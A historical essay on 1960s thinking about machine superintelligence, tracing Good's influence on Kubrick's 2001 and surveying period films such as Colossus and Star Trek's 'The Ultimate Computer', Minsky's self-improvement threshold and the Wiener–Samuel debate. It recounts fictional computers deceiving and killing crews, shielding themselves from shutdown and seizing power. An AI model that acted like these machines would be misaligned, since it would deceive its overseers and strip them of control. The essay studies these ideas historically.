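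Banks published a photograph of Good and Ordway together at the Borehamwood studios, just north of London, during production. Good was then working at Oxford, within easy reach. According to a Virginia Tech library article, his consulting also came before his move to America in 1967. Most likely, he advised Kubrick in England from late 1965 and continued by letter from Virginia. The obituary writers probably knew about the move and assumed that a famous American director worked in Hollywood. Kubrick did travel to the United States, so the two could have met there, but it would have been too late to affect HAL's scenes much.

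In Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, recorded in 2011, Minsky recalled that Kubrick turned up one day to ask about using computer graphics in the film. Kubrick decided that animators could do the job better, but he was intrigued by artificial intelligence and invited Minsky to the studios. When Kubrick asked whether computers would be able to speak coherently by 2001, Minsky said that their voices would be very good but doubted that they would understand much of what they were saying. In *I created part of 2001*, Minsky (2011) adds that the visit lasted about three days and that he sketched the mechanical hands of the film's space pods on the back of an envelope.

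A report from the time gives a different impression. Brain Pickings' *November 27, 1965* (2013) recounts that the physicist Jeremy Bernstein taped a long interview with Kubrick in November 1965 and published a profile of him in *The New Yorker* a year later. In a passage reprinted by Afflictor, Bernstein wrote that Kubrick asked Minsky whether computers were likely to do what he planned for them by 2001, and was pleased to learn that they were. In the film, HAL plainly understands what it is saying. Minsky may have been more hopeful in the 1960s than he remembered, or Kubrick may have heard the answer he wanted. Bernstein's account is probably better evidence of what Kubrick believed, because Minsky was speaking some 45 years later, when he already knew how well computers could talk in 2001.

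### The prologue

Kubrick planned to open the film with about ten minutes of black-and-white interviews with scientists and other thinkers. *Are We Alone?* (Hunt, 2006) recounts that he sent Caras around the world with a 35mm camera to film them. Kubrick's assistant Anthony Frewin told Barnes (2005), in *2001 The Secrets of Kubrick's Classic*, that Kubrick feared people would expect a film about bug-eyed monsters, and wanted to show that extraterrestrial life was a legitimate scientific question. The crew recorded 21 interviews in 1966. Carl Sagan is not among the interviewees because he asked for editorial control and a share of the takings.

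Good was one of the 21, and *Fiction's Most Realistic Vision of Our Astrobiological Future?* (2009) lists Minsky as another. Frewin searched for the film years later without success, but he found the transcripts that Kubrick's secretary had prepared for the editing and published them in 2005 as *Are We Alone?*. Good had suggested that computers might have personality traits and that the next stage of human evolution might be telepathic communication. In 2005 Good told the newspaper that he stood by this. He said that his Windows 98 computer told lies and often forced him to shut it down improperly, and that "such behaviour in a human would be called neurotic".

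The closest surviving parallel to Good's argument came from Gerald Feinberg, a physicist at Columbia University. Jerome Agel printed his interview in *The Making of Kubrick's 2001* (1970), and Scraps from the Loft reproduces it. Feinberg hoped that the superintelligent machine would not be "literally mankind's last invention". He said some people worried that such machines might decide human beings were unnecessary. He disagreed because he thought even a superintelligent machine would have only the motives people gave it. If the machines began "improving themselves or inventing new things", the results would be as much our inventions as theirs.

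Within a few sentences, Feinberg mentions a superhuman machine, a last invention and machines that improve themselves, but he does not name Good. He could have read the 1965 paper, or the interviewer may have raised the subject. Feinberg, Good and Frederick Durant, an official at the Smithsonian's air and space museum, all discussed machines with personalities, emotions or mental illnesses, and a museum official is unlikely to have brought up neurotic computers unprompted. Durant spoke of machines that feel "pain and pleasure", and Abrams quotes a February 1966 draft in which Kubrick described HAL as a conscious being capable of both. The questions therefore probably came from Kubrick's own interests at the time. If he also supplied the question about the last invention, he most likely got the idea from Good, with whom he had been corresponding since November.

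Feinberg's answer is not very reassuring, because who deserves credit for a machine's inventions has little to do with who controls them, and people can give a machine motives that turn out badly. Good had made a similar point in 1959. HAL is an example, since it works for the mission's planners and kills the crew because it believes they are endangering the mission.

The other interviewees were divided. Durant thought machines might eventually make more rational decisions than people and governments might hand some decisions over to them, but not for at least ten years. Freeman Dyson, a physicist at Princeton, thought the natural limits of electronic machines fell far short of the human mind. He expected people to create intelligence by building machines from biological materials, and he thought such machines could go far beyond anything that existed.

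Frewin said that Kubrick dropped the prologue because the film was getting too long. According to Agel's book, Kubrick decided this after showing the film to executives of MGM, the studio that paid for it. Both accounts may be true. The 21 people in the ten-minute prologue would have averaged less than half a minute each, so audiences would have heard at most a remark about a last invention, without the argument behind it. They would still have learned more about an intelligence explosion from that remark than from anything left in the film.

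### What Kubrick said about machines

Kubrick discussed intelligent machines at length after the film opened. In an April 1968 interview for *The New York Times*, *In 2001, Will Love Be a Seven-letter Word?*, he told Kloman that HAL had emotions because most advanced computer technologists thought that computers "more intelligent than men" might need them, perhaps as a "useful short-cut to forming attitudes". This is sensible, because an animal that had to work out from first principles whether to run from a predator would usually decide too late, while fear gives it an answer immediately. A machine that had to act quickly on incomplete information might need something similar.

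Kubrick made a stronger claim to Gelmis. Once a computer was more intelligent than people and could learn from experience, he said, most advanced theorists believed it would inevitably develop fear, love, hate and envy, and could have a nervous breakdown. But learning would not necessarily give a machine the whole range of human emotions. It could have a short cut for avoiding danger without feeling envy. Feinberg, whom Kubrick's crew had interviewed, thought intelligent machines probably wouldn't think as people do. Kubrick also had a dramatic reason to favour emotional computers. He told Gelmis that HAL was the central character of that part of the film, and a character who has a breakdown is easier to follow than one with an alien mind.

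Kubrick said he wanted viewers to imagine sharing a planet with machines that had "as much, or more, intelligence as human beings", a situation he expected soon. He did not say in either interview that such machines might design better ones. The enormous advances he described were made by extraterrestrials. He reasoned that some civilisations must be millions of years older than ours, and that their members would become part machine, then entirely machine, and perhaps eventually pure energy. They would be as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. Like the books on extraterrestrial life, Kubrick allowed millions of years for these advances, so he did not need an intelligence explosion to explain godlike minds.

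He also ran into the difficulty that John W. Campbell had described to Vinge. His team tried to find a way to show an extraterrestrial, but concluded that "you cannot imagine the unimaginable" and used a plain black slab instead. At the end of the film, the slab's makers put Bowman in what Kubrick called a "human zoo". Good had suggested in "The Human Preserve" that humanity was living in one, but Clarke had written about aliens who watch over humanity before Good did, so Kubrick didn't need to get the idea from Good.

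### HAL and Good's argument

HAL meets only part of Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. A BBC interviewer in the film says it can reproduce, or at least mimic, most of the activities of the human brain with far greater speed and reliability. HAL beats Poole at chess and runs the ship. But it never thinks of anything a human couldn't. It lies, pleads and reads lips, as a clever person might, and Bowman outwits it by entering through an emergency airlock.

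The argument that a machine could design better machines is missing from *2001*. People built HAL, and as Bowman disconnects it, HAL says that an instructor taught it to sing a song. Nobody asks it to design anything. Its twin on Earth has the same abilities, and HAL does not become more intelligent during the voyage.

The film does dramatise Good's proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. HAL knows the mission's real purpose, which its makers have kept from Bowman and Poole. It doesn't tell the two men about this or about its plan to kill them, and a machine that hides such things is unlikely to tell people honestly how to control it.

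HAL does not undergo an intelligence explosion, and Bowman can end the danger by disconnecting its memory by hand, in a room he can enter. A machine that had been redesigning itself for years might have no such room, or might have copies elsewhere. Viewers saw that disconnecting a dangerous machine could be difficult and cost lives, but that a brave man with a simple tool could do it.

Kubrick considered another form of control, in which one machine checks another. Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick* reprints part of a draft in which a second HAL tells Bowman, as he disconnects the first, that he is doing the right thing because HAL has become "dangerously unreliable". It introduces itself as "Hal's friend". In the finished film, the twin on Earth that catches HAL's mistake has a similar role. Such a check works only if the two machines don't fail in the same way and don't join forces as the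 rival computers do in Jones's novel *Colossus*.

The roboticist Hans Moravec claims in *Stanley Kubrick's A.I. film and my Mind Children book* that HAL reflected Minsky's ideas about machines transcending humanity. But HAL does not transcend humanity in the film, and Minsky's own memories of the visit are about speech, chess and mechanical hands. Kubrick did talk about leaving biology behind, but he was describing the future of people and extraterrestrials.

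IBM evidently treated the film's murderous computer as an advertising problem. In August 1966 Kubrick asked Caras whether the company knew that a main theme of the story was "a psychotic computer". Caras had explained this to IBM's head of public relations, including that HAL causes human deaths. IBM had no objection as long as the film did not associate its name with the equipment failure, and it had its logos taken off the ship's instrument panels.

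### "Minsky and Good" in the novel

Clarke's novel, which came out in July 1968, explains much that Kubrick left unclear. HAL breaks down because its makers have ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission, and the strain of deceiving the crew makes it neurotic. In the novel, HAL's origins go back to the 1980s, when "Minsky and Good" showed how neural networks could be "self replicated" according to any learning program. Engineers could then grow an artificial brain much as a human brain develops, but its details would be far too complicated for people to understand.

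Clarke invented this discovery, but it resembles the neural network that Good proposed in 1965. Pairing Good with Minsky is odder. Minsky had built an early neural network machine in the 1950s, but when the novel appeared he was about to publish a book on the limitations of perceptrons. *Professor Jack Good* says that Clarke quoted Good's paper to explain how HAL got a mind of its own, but Clarke credited the two men with a fictional discovery and did not mention ultraintelligence or an intelligence explosion.

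In Clarke's account, "self replicated" means that a program builds up a network inside a machine that people are making, not that machines make other machines. The resulting brain does not produce a better one. Clarke also says that nobody can understand the details, which makes an explosion harder to start for the same reason that Lem's black boxes did.

The novel comes closest to an intelligence explosion in its history of computing. Clarke wrote that breakthroughs came about every twenty years, with vacuum tubes in the 1940s, microelectronics in the 1960s and artificial brains that could be grown in the 1980s, and that many people were already worried about the next one. But the breakthroughs come at a steady pace, whereas they would come faster and faster if machines had taken over the design work.

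Good was pleased with the mention. According to *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he later wished Clarke had written "1990s" instead of "1980s", though the book might then have had to be called *2011*.

The film reached far more people than any of Good's writings. Abrams reports that it took $3 million in its first eleven weeks, when it showed only on special curved screens in a few cities, and another $6 million on general release. An average American cinema ticket cost about $1.30 in 1968, so $9 million represents at most about seven million tickets, and probably fewer, since the special screenings charged more.

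Most of those people would have learned little about how machines might progress. The film has 40 to 46 minutes of dialogue in well over two hours, and Kubrick told Gelmis that explaining art contributed nothing but "a superficial 'cultural' value". Viewers could have concluded that a computer might soon be as clever as a person, might have feelings and might turn on its crew. Only those who read the novel would have seen Good's name, and they would have had to look up what he was known for.

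### Other computers on the screen

In several other films and television dramas of the period, computers seized power. In Jean-Luc Godard's *Alphaville* (1965), filmed in contemporary Paris without futuristic sets, a computer called Alpha 60 governs the city. It has banned emotion and poetry, and it removes words from the dictionary so that people lose the ideas that go with them. People who weep or behave illogically face execution. A secret agent, Lemmy Caution, answers the computer's questions with riddles it cannot resolve, and it breaks down.

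In Godard's *Alphaville*, the computer Alpha 60 controls people mainly by controlling their language. The film satirizes technocracy and has no chain of better and better machines. Its ending also reassures viewers that poetry will always be beyond a machine, whereas Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person in all intellectual activities, which would include poetry.

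*The War Machines*, a four-part story in the BBC serial *Doctor Who*, aired in June and July 1966. Its computer, WOTAN, is installed in London's new Post Office Tower, and its inventor plans to link it to other computers around the world. WOTAN concludes that people can no longer be trusted to run the planet. It hypnotises some of them, partly by telephone, and has them build armed robots to attack London. The Doctor reprograms one of the robots and sends it to destroy WOTAN.

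WOTAN, the computer in the *Doctor Who* serial *The War Machines*, has other machines built, which HAL does not. But these robots are weapons, much less intelligent than WOTAN, and simple enough for the Doctor to reprogram one and take it over. An intelligence explosion would require WOTAN to build a computer more intelligent than itself. About five million people watched each episode, close to the number who could have bought tickets for *2001* in its early run. Many were children, and the lesson for them was that a clever computer should not be connected to everything.

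The *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" aired in the United States on 8 March 1968, less than four weeks before *2001* opened. Richard Daystrom, a celebrated computer designer, installs his new M-5 computer on the starship *Enterprise*, where it does the work of most of the crew. It handles the first tests better than the captain, James Kirk. Then it destroys an unmanned freighter, takes extra power from the ship's engines, and surrounds itself with a force field so that nobody can unplug it. In a war game, it attacks other ships with its weapons at full power and kills hundreds of people. Kirk persuades it that it is guilty of murder, and it shuts itself down.

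The M-5 protects itself much better than HAL, and by seizing power it comes close to the machine that Good thought might improve itself by acquiring new equipment. But it uses the power for defence and does not become more intelligent. A human, Daystrom, designed both the M-5 and the four unsuccessful models before it. He copied the patterns of his own mind into the M-5, which has his conscience as well as his instability. Kirk's argument works only because the machine shares human ideas of guilt, and nobody could count on that with a machine several generations removed from any human designer.

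*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), Joseph Sargent's film of Jones's novel, follows the book's main events. The scientists watch on a screen as the two computers advance to mathematics that nobody else can follow, and their pleasure turns to alarm. The film shows a machine surpassing its designers within hours more clearly than any other film of the period.

In its closing broadcast to the world, Colossus promises to solve famine, overpopulation and disease under its "absolute authority". It announces that it will extend itself into more machines devoted to truth and knowledge, and that its creator, Charles Forbin, will supervise the building of these "new and superior machines" on Crete. This is nearly the whole design argument, since a machine more capable than its makers plans better machines and people only carry out the construction. But the broadcast doesn't suggest that the new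 machines would plan still better ones, or that the process would speed up.

Colossus has won before it builds anything, so viewers could easily have taken the new machines as a detail of its dictatorship. They could also have noticed that nobody could stop the process at one generation of machines. The film was not a commercial success, and relatively few people saw it in cinemas in 1970.

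## What did artificial intelligence researchers of the 1960s say about it?

Kubrick's two best-known advisers on thinking machines were Minsky, who worked in artificial intelligence, and Good, who did not. In 1965 Good remarked that people seldom raised the idea of an intelligence explosion outside science fiction, and later accounts give much the same impression. Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists Good, Cade and two fiction writers for the 1960s, but nobody from the mainstream AI research groups at MIT, Carnegie, Stanford and Edinburgh, which were trying to build intelligent programs.

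Researchers at MIT and IBM wrote about programs that improve themselves and machines that design better machines. In 1966, Minsky told a large magazine audience that the world would not be the same once such machines existed. But hardly anyone in the field developed a full argument about the idea, and the field's standard collection of papers did not discuss it.

### Self-improvement as a research topic

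The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 covers self-improvement in three sentences, as the fifth of its seven topics. McCarthy and his colleagues wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, that some existing schemes for this deserved study, and that researchers could probably also study the question in the abstract. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that the proposal introduces the whole problem of artificial intelligence without describing human intelligence or arguing that machines can have it. It treats self-improvement just as briefly, and the three sentences would apply to a checkers program that adjusts its own weights as well as to a machine that redesigns itself.

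McCarthy, who gave the field its name, was more specific in a 1958 paper on programs with common sense, which he presented at a conference near London. He listed five features that a program would need in order to learn as well as people do. One was the ability to improve all but its most routine behaviour, including its own method of improving. This made recursive self-improvement a design requirement, but McCarthy did not ask how fast such a program would improve or where it would stop. In his example task, the program had to work out that a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport should walk to his car and drive.

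At IBM in the late 1950s, Richard Friedberg had a computer write its own short programs by changing instructions more or less at random and keeping those that seemed to go with success. Minsky reported in his 1961 survey, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, that the machine took about a thousand times longer than pure chance to solve some very simple problems. Friedberg's method judged each instruction separately, but an instruction is useful only in combination with others, so the machine often threw away parts of a good program.

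The Carnegie group's General Problem Solver, by Newell, Simon and Shaw, compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference between them, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. A person had to give it a list of the kinds of difference that mattered. The group tried to make the program improve that list itself, treating this as another problem to solve. Minsky wrote in 1966 that the group had left this work unfinished because they had trouble getting programs to communicate with one another, and that they could probably now complete it.

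### Minsky's threshold

*Information*, Scientific American's September 1966 special issue on computing, opened with an article by McCarthy and ended with one by Minsky on artificial intelligence. Minsky spent most of his article on what a few programs could do. One of them, Daniel Bobrow's Student, solved algebra problems typed in English. In one problem, Mary is 24, twice as old as Ann was when Mary was as old as Ann is now. Student restated the past ages as ages some number of years ago, set up the equations and found that Ann is 18.

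Minsky turned to self-improvement only on the last page. He said no existing program could make an important change in its own basic structure. To improve itself substantially, a program would need some understanding of how it solved problems and some ability to recognise an improvement. He saw no reason why a machine could not have both. A machine with a model of its own workings could apply its problem-solving ability to improving itself. Existing programs were "not quite smart enough", because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once people had written programs that could really improve themselves, he expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin. He found it hard to say how close this threshold was.

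Minsky reached Good's conclusion by a different route. Good's argument begins with an ultraintelligent machine, while Minsky's needs only a program good enough at programming to work on a program as complicated as itself. He did not say that this takes superhuman ability. His threshold is closer to von Neumann's. If a program can improve only programs a tenth as complicated as itself, and those can improve only programs a tenth as complicated again, each program in the chain is simpler than the last, and the improvements soon end. A program that can improve programs as complicated as itself does not have this limit, and a small gain in ability could be enough to get a program past the threshold.

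Minsky gave no argument that the process would be rapid, and his own examples suggest one reason to doubt it. Thomas Evans's program for solving geometrical analogies had taken several minutes per problem, mainly because it did not fit into the computer's main memory all at once. If a program tested each change to itself on a hundred such problems at five minutes each, it would need more than eight hours to find out whether a single change had helped. Minsky thought Evans's program would take a few seconds per problem with the large new memory at MIT, which would cut the test to under ten minutes. The speed of improvement therefore depends on how quickly a machine can test its ideas as well as on how good they are.

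Minsky was firmer about the outcome. He wrote that it was reasonable to doubt that machines would ever be intelligent, but unreasonable to think that they could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". He left open whether people could keep control of them, "assuming that we would want to". Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprinted the passage fifty years later, but cut the remark about stopping and presented the rest as a warning. That description seems generous to Minsky, who recommended no precautions and was apparently unsure whether control was desirable.

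Minsky credited nobody in the passage. He had helped with Good's 1962 anthology and probably knew the chapter about the baby Newton, but he could also have reached the idea on his own. In his part of the Dartmouth proposal, he had wanted a machine that would build a model of its surroundings and try out solutions in that model first. His 1961 survey discussed machines with models of themselves. In the 1966 passage, the machine also uses the model to make changes.

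At least one group of writers outside the field said they took Minsky's sentence about rapid evolution seriously. Their essay, reproduced as Sense of Rebellion's *human enhancement beyond the machine age*, quoted the sentence and urged designers of toys, homes and cities to feel "some sense of urgency".

### What the surveys left out

Newcomers to the field in the mid-1960s were most likely to start with *Computers and Thought* (1963), in which Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman collected about twenty papers on programs that played games, proved theorems, answered questions or imitated human thinking. The first was Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. Turing wrote that a machine could observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its programs to achieve some purpose better, and he expected this in the near future. The book also reprinted Minsky's survey, in which he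 wrote that intelligent problem-solving machines might dominate the coming era. No paper in the book connected self-improvement with machine dominance.

In their introduction, the editors Feigenbaum and Feldman borrowed an idea from Paul Armer, head of the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked largely for the US Air Force. In "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines", a 1960 paper that the book reprinted, Armer proposed that intelligence is a continuum with many dimensions, on which both people and machines can be placed. The editors admitted that their programs were still near the low end, but argued that nobody had shown an insurmountable obstacle to reaching human intelligence.

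Armer's continuum leads to the question of what lies beyond the human level, but the editors treated human ability as the goal and did not ask it. Minsky saw in 1966 that the same reasoning extends past that level, since if nothing stops a machine before it reaches human intelligence, something special would have to stop it there.

Good gave one of his two talks on ultraintelligent machines in the artificial intelligence sessions of an engineers' meeting in January 1963. *Computers and Thought* came out the same year, two years before his printed paper, so Feigenbaum and Feldman could have known his argument only from the talk, the anthology or the IBM report.

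### Wiener against Samuel

The closest thing to a public debate took place in *Science* in 1960, without Good's involvement. Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people have put into it. His main evidence was Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM, which could beat Samuel after ten to twenty hours of practice. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

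The programmer could still have switched the computer off in the middle of a game, but he could no longer predict its moves. Wiener argued that people who can't predict a machine may also be unable to control it if it works much faster than they do. They may not know when to switch it off because they understand what it was doing only after it has done it, like a driver who reacts after his car has hit the wall. Wiener compared them to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because their bodies don't tell them what position they are in.

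Wiener next argued that people should be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He gave the example of a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible, which may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock. He also considered a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It would have to train on war games, because people could not survive enough real nuclear wars to train it. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

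He also saw a contradiction in wanting a machine to be both intelligent and obedient. Slave owners had wanted both from their slaves, and he supposed that clever Greek slaves had often ended up ruling their less intelligent Roman masters.

Wiener came close to the idea of recursive self-improvement when he described levels of learning. A simple program scores each possible move by fixed rules. A learning program changes the rules after studying past games. A program at a higher level could decide how much of the past to study, and there could be further levels above that. He saw no definite limit to the number of levels machines could reach. He thought the brain would remain better at some level for a long time, though that level might keep rising. But his machines learn to play better and do not design other machines, and he did not suggest in the article that their progress would make further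 progress faster. The danger he described requires only a fast machine with a badly chosen goal.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are either its programmer's or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. To think otherwise, he argued, one would have to believe in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

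Samuel expected programs that would modify their own rules, programs that would modify how they modified them, and eventually a machine that would design and build another with greater abilities. But he insisted that a machine could do none of this until somebody had told it how to proceed. In *Fortune* in 1964, Burck reported Samuel's similar view that people would have to understand more and more to give such instructions, and would therefore stay on top.

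Samuel, a leading researcher, had granted the main step of Good's argument in a major journal five years before Good's best-known paper, but had denied that it was dangerous. When Muehlhauser published his timeline in 2012, he asked a sceptical reader to name anyone who had criticised the idea of an explosion before 1993. Samuel had criticised at least the claim that people would lose control of it.

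His reply doesn't answer Wiener's main objection, however. The bottle factory has no will, but it bankrupts its owner by doing exactly what he told it to. A machine that derives subsidiary aims by following rules can easily derive harmful ones. Wiener's argument requires only that people sometimes give bad instructions and notice too late.

Samuel's claim that people would stay ahead of machines is also weaker than it looks. He told *Fortune* that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine would have. But he hadn't known how to play checkers as well as his program did, only how to write a program that would learn. He explained that the program won through memory, accuracy and speed, and that it had no knowledge a person could not have. That may be true, but a machine with only those advantages would still design better computers than people could.

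Samuel allowed one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought building a reasonable copy of the brain's wiring was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck estimated that duplicating the brain would cost more than a quintillion dollars, even at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. That figure is roughly a hundred million times too high. With the article's own numbers of 10 billion cells and an average of 100 connections each, the cells would cost $500 million and the connections $10 billion, for a total of less than half of what the United States spent on landing people on the Moon. Samuel's doubts rested on how little was known about the brain's wiring, which was a much better reason than the price.

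Wiener returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book published in 1964, the year he died. He considered three questions on which he thought cybernetics touched religion: whether machines can learn, whether they can reproduce themselves, and how people and machines should divide work. The title refers to the clay servant that a rabbi of Prague brought to life in Jewish legend. Wiener argued that a creator can play a real game against his own creature, as a programmer does when he loses to his own checkers program.

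The chapter on reproduction describes how one machine can in effect serve as the pattern for another that works in the same way. An engineer feeds the same random electrical noise into an unknown device and a bank of standard devices. Multiplying the unknown device's output by each standard device's output, and averaging over time, gives the proportions in which to combine the standard devices. The combination then responds to any signal approximately as the unknown device does. This is the closest the book comes to Good's subject, but nothing in the procedure can make the copy better than the original, so repeating it would not produce better and better machines.

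Wiener's remedy was for people to think more. He warned that machines would not free them from the need to think, and he ridiculed "gadget worshippers" who hoped to hand over responsibility for their decisions. Cade and Good later worried that people would be tempted to do the same.

Long after Wiener's death, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commented on a paper that Wiener had written in 1952. Wiener then believed that machines were too bulky and too simple to threaten anyone, and that the only dangers were those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel told him much the same in 1960. Samuel thought that Wiener developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation after 1952, and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. Computers had certainly done far more good than harm by 1981, but Wiener's worst cases concerned machines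 that could learn to run a war, and the record of payroll and filing systems is little evidence about those.

### Critics who denied the premise

Other critics thought machines would never become capable enough for this to matter. Mortimer Taube, a pioneer of computerised indexing for libraries, published *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* in 1961. He accused researchers of assuming that a machine could do something, working out what would follow, and then forgetting that they had only assumed it. He also argued that computers handle symbols only by their form, and that a sentence's meaning isn't a matter of form, so a computer could not really translate or understand.

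The first complaint applies to Good, who *defined* an ultraintelligent machine and then reasoned about what it would do, though he went on to argue that somebody could build one. Taube's second argument assumes what he needed to prove, that no set of formal rules could capture meaning. A few years later, Bobrow's program captured a little meaning within the narrow domain of school algebra.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, came to the subject through RAND, where his brother Stuart worked and where he became a consultant himself in the mid-1960s. "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence," his paper issued by RAND in December 1965, described quick early success on simple cases followed by disappointment in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He thought people relied on abilities that programs lacked. A chess player is vaguely aware of the whole board and zeroes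 in on a promising area without going through the alternatives one by one. A listener uses the situation to settle what an ambiguous sentence means, without listing every possible meaning.

Dreyfus rejected Feigenbaum and Feldman's talk of progress along Armer's continuum. By their standard, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim to have made progress towards the Moon. This is a good objection to predicting success by extrapolating from past progress. It also applies to Minsky's threshold, because programs that improved much simpler programs might not have been a step towards one that could improve itself. But at most, Dreyfus had given reasons to doubt the methods of 1965, and other methods might still have succeeded.

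In The Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, recalled people telling him not to bother pointing out the confusion in Dreyfus's account of why machines could play checkers but not chess, since machine translation really had run into difficulties. Papert replied that his essay was long because he wanted to show that such errors were more than occasional. By then a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt, also at MIT, had beaten Dreyfus. The game embarrassed Dreyfus but settled very little, because a program can win at chess without being able to design anything.

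Taube and Dreyfus questioned the first step of Good's argument, that the machine could exist. Researchers who answered them therefore had to defend the claim that a machine could match a person at all, and had little reason to discuss what would happen after one did.

### Why researchers said so little

The best-documented explanation is that the work was hard. Minsky counted only about thirty experiments at the level of those he described, each confined to a narrow problem. Researchers couldn't simply combine old programs, because each represented objects and ideas in its own way. Burck quoted John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge, who compared researchers to pioneers on the edge of a new continent who had "tested [their] axes on twigs". Researchers in this position had good reason to leave the question of a machine that redesigns itself to others. But difficulty can't be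 the whole explanation, because Minsky described the obstacles and the threshold within a few pages of each other.

Accepting Good's argument also would not have changed the programs a researcher wrote, which may have mattered as much. Minsky, in his version, at least named two abilities that a program would need, and researchers could have tried to supply them. This explanation is conjecture, as no researcher of the period is known to have given it as a reason.

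There is some evidence that researchers worried about alarming people. Burck noted that many of them shuddered at the phrase "artificial intelligence" because it upset people who thought imitating the brain was sacrilegious. Armer wrote his paper to calm hostility and improve the climate for research, so he was unlikely to announce in it that machines would far surpass human intelligence. Reporters did ask alarming questions. U.S. News & World Report asked Robert Fano, director of Project MAC, MIT's large computing project, whether anyone should halt computer technology before it was too late. Fano answered that stopping it would be like trying to keep a river from reaching the sea, and that people should build dams to control the flow.

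Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, who interviewed many of the early researchers for their histories of the field, describe IBM backing away from artificial intelligence around 1960, partly because the idea of thinking machines made customers uneasy. Samuel probably meant what he said when he answered Wiener that year, even though he worked for IBM at the time. He was just as dismissive of Wiener's fears in 1981, long after he had left IBM for Stanford.

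It is harder to establish whether researchers in the 1960s kept quiet to protect their funding. The strongest evidence comes from 1972, when Donald Michie gathered ten people on Lake Como to discuss the social effects of their work. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. Michie chose Good's 1965 paper as one of the background texts and asked the participants how serious they thought the risk of an ultimate "take-over" by machines was. The dangers they listed included losing control of systems too complex to understand. But McCarthy held that it was "too early to speculate", and the group signed a noncommittal conclusion.

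Powell calls the argument that it was too early disingenuous. Michie had planned a meeting entirely about threats. Then a British government review by the mathematician James Lighthill put his funding in danger, and by the time the group reported, it was giving the benefits roughly as much space as the threats. Powell suggests that the review influenced this change. McCarthy's motive seems to have been different, since he believed that artificial intelligence would help people choose good policies. In the United States, by contrast, military funding for the field was growing in the mid-1960s, and Minsky published his prediction in a popular magazine while he depended on that funding. No document from the 1960s shows a researcher dropping the subject to please a funder.

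Good's position as an outsider may also have counted against him. He was a statistician with no laboratory, no program to demonstrate and no students in the field. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a neural network, while MIT and Carnegie concentrated on programs that manipulated symbols. Readers who came to his 1965 paper for its theory of memory could have taken the paragraph on the explosion for a flourish. But Powell describes him as an integral member of the British research community, and Minsky, Selfridge and Michie had all worked on his anthology. All three had the chance to take up his idea, but in the 1960s only Minsky published anything like it.

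The last explanation is secrecy. According to *Irving John (Jack) Good*, Good could not talk in the 1960s about his wartime codebreaking or his later work at the government's codebreaking headquarters, where he stayed until 1959. Readers therefore did not know that this statistician speculating about computers had been among the first people to use electronic ones. They might have taken him more seriously if they had known, but that too is a guess. His argument used no secret facts, and he published it openly within months of leaving the headquarters.

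## What did people in the 1960s expect of machine intelligence, and when?

Researchers who rarely wrote about an intelligence explosion were much more willing to predict when the step before it, a machine as capable as a person, would arrive. Herbert Simon, who had helped write the General Problem Solver, gave the most famous dates. In a 1957 talk he said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and computers would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.

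Chess mattered because many early researchers thought the principles behind great chess would underlie all intelligent behaviour, so a champion program would be most of the way to a thinking machine. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. It could only play chess, and it won largely by examining some 200 million positions a second.

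Simon also predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this to 1965, when it appeared in his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. But Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced the prediction to 1960, which makes its deadline 1980, and found it less sweeping in context. Simon expected people to go on working, because employers would use machines where their advantage over people was greatest. If a machine does bookkeeping a hundred times as fast as a person but digs foundations only twice as fast, and machines are scarce, their owners will use them for bookkeeping and pay people to dig. Simon thought people would keep rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and jobs that depend on meeting others face to face.

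Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant a machine with human-level intelligence. But "any work" includes designing machines. By the design argument, machines that could do any work could design better successors, and their advantages over people would not stay fixed. Simon described a settled division of labour and did not consider this possibility.

In 1961, aged 33, Minsky wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". By 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

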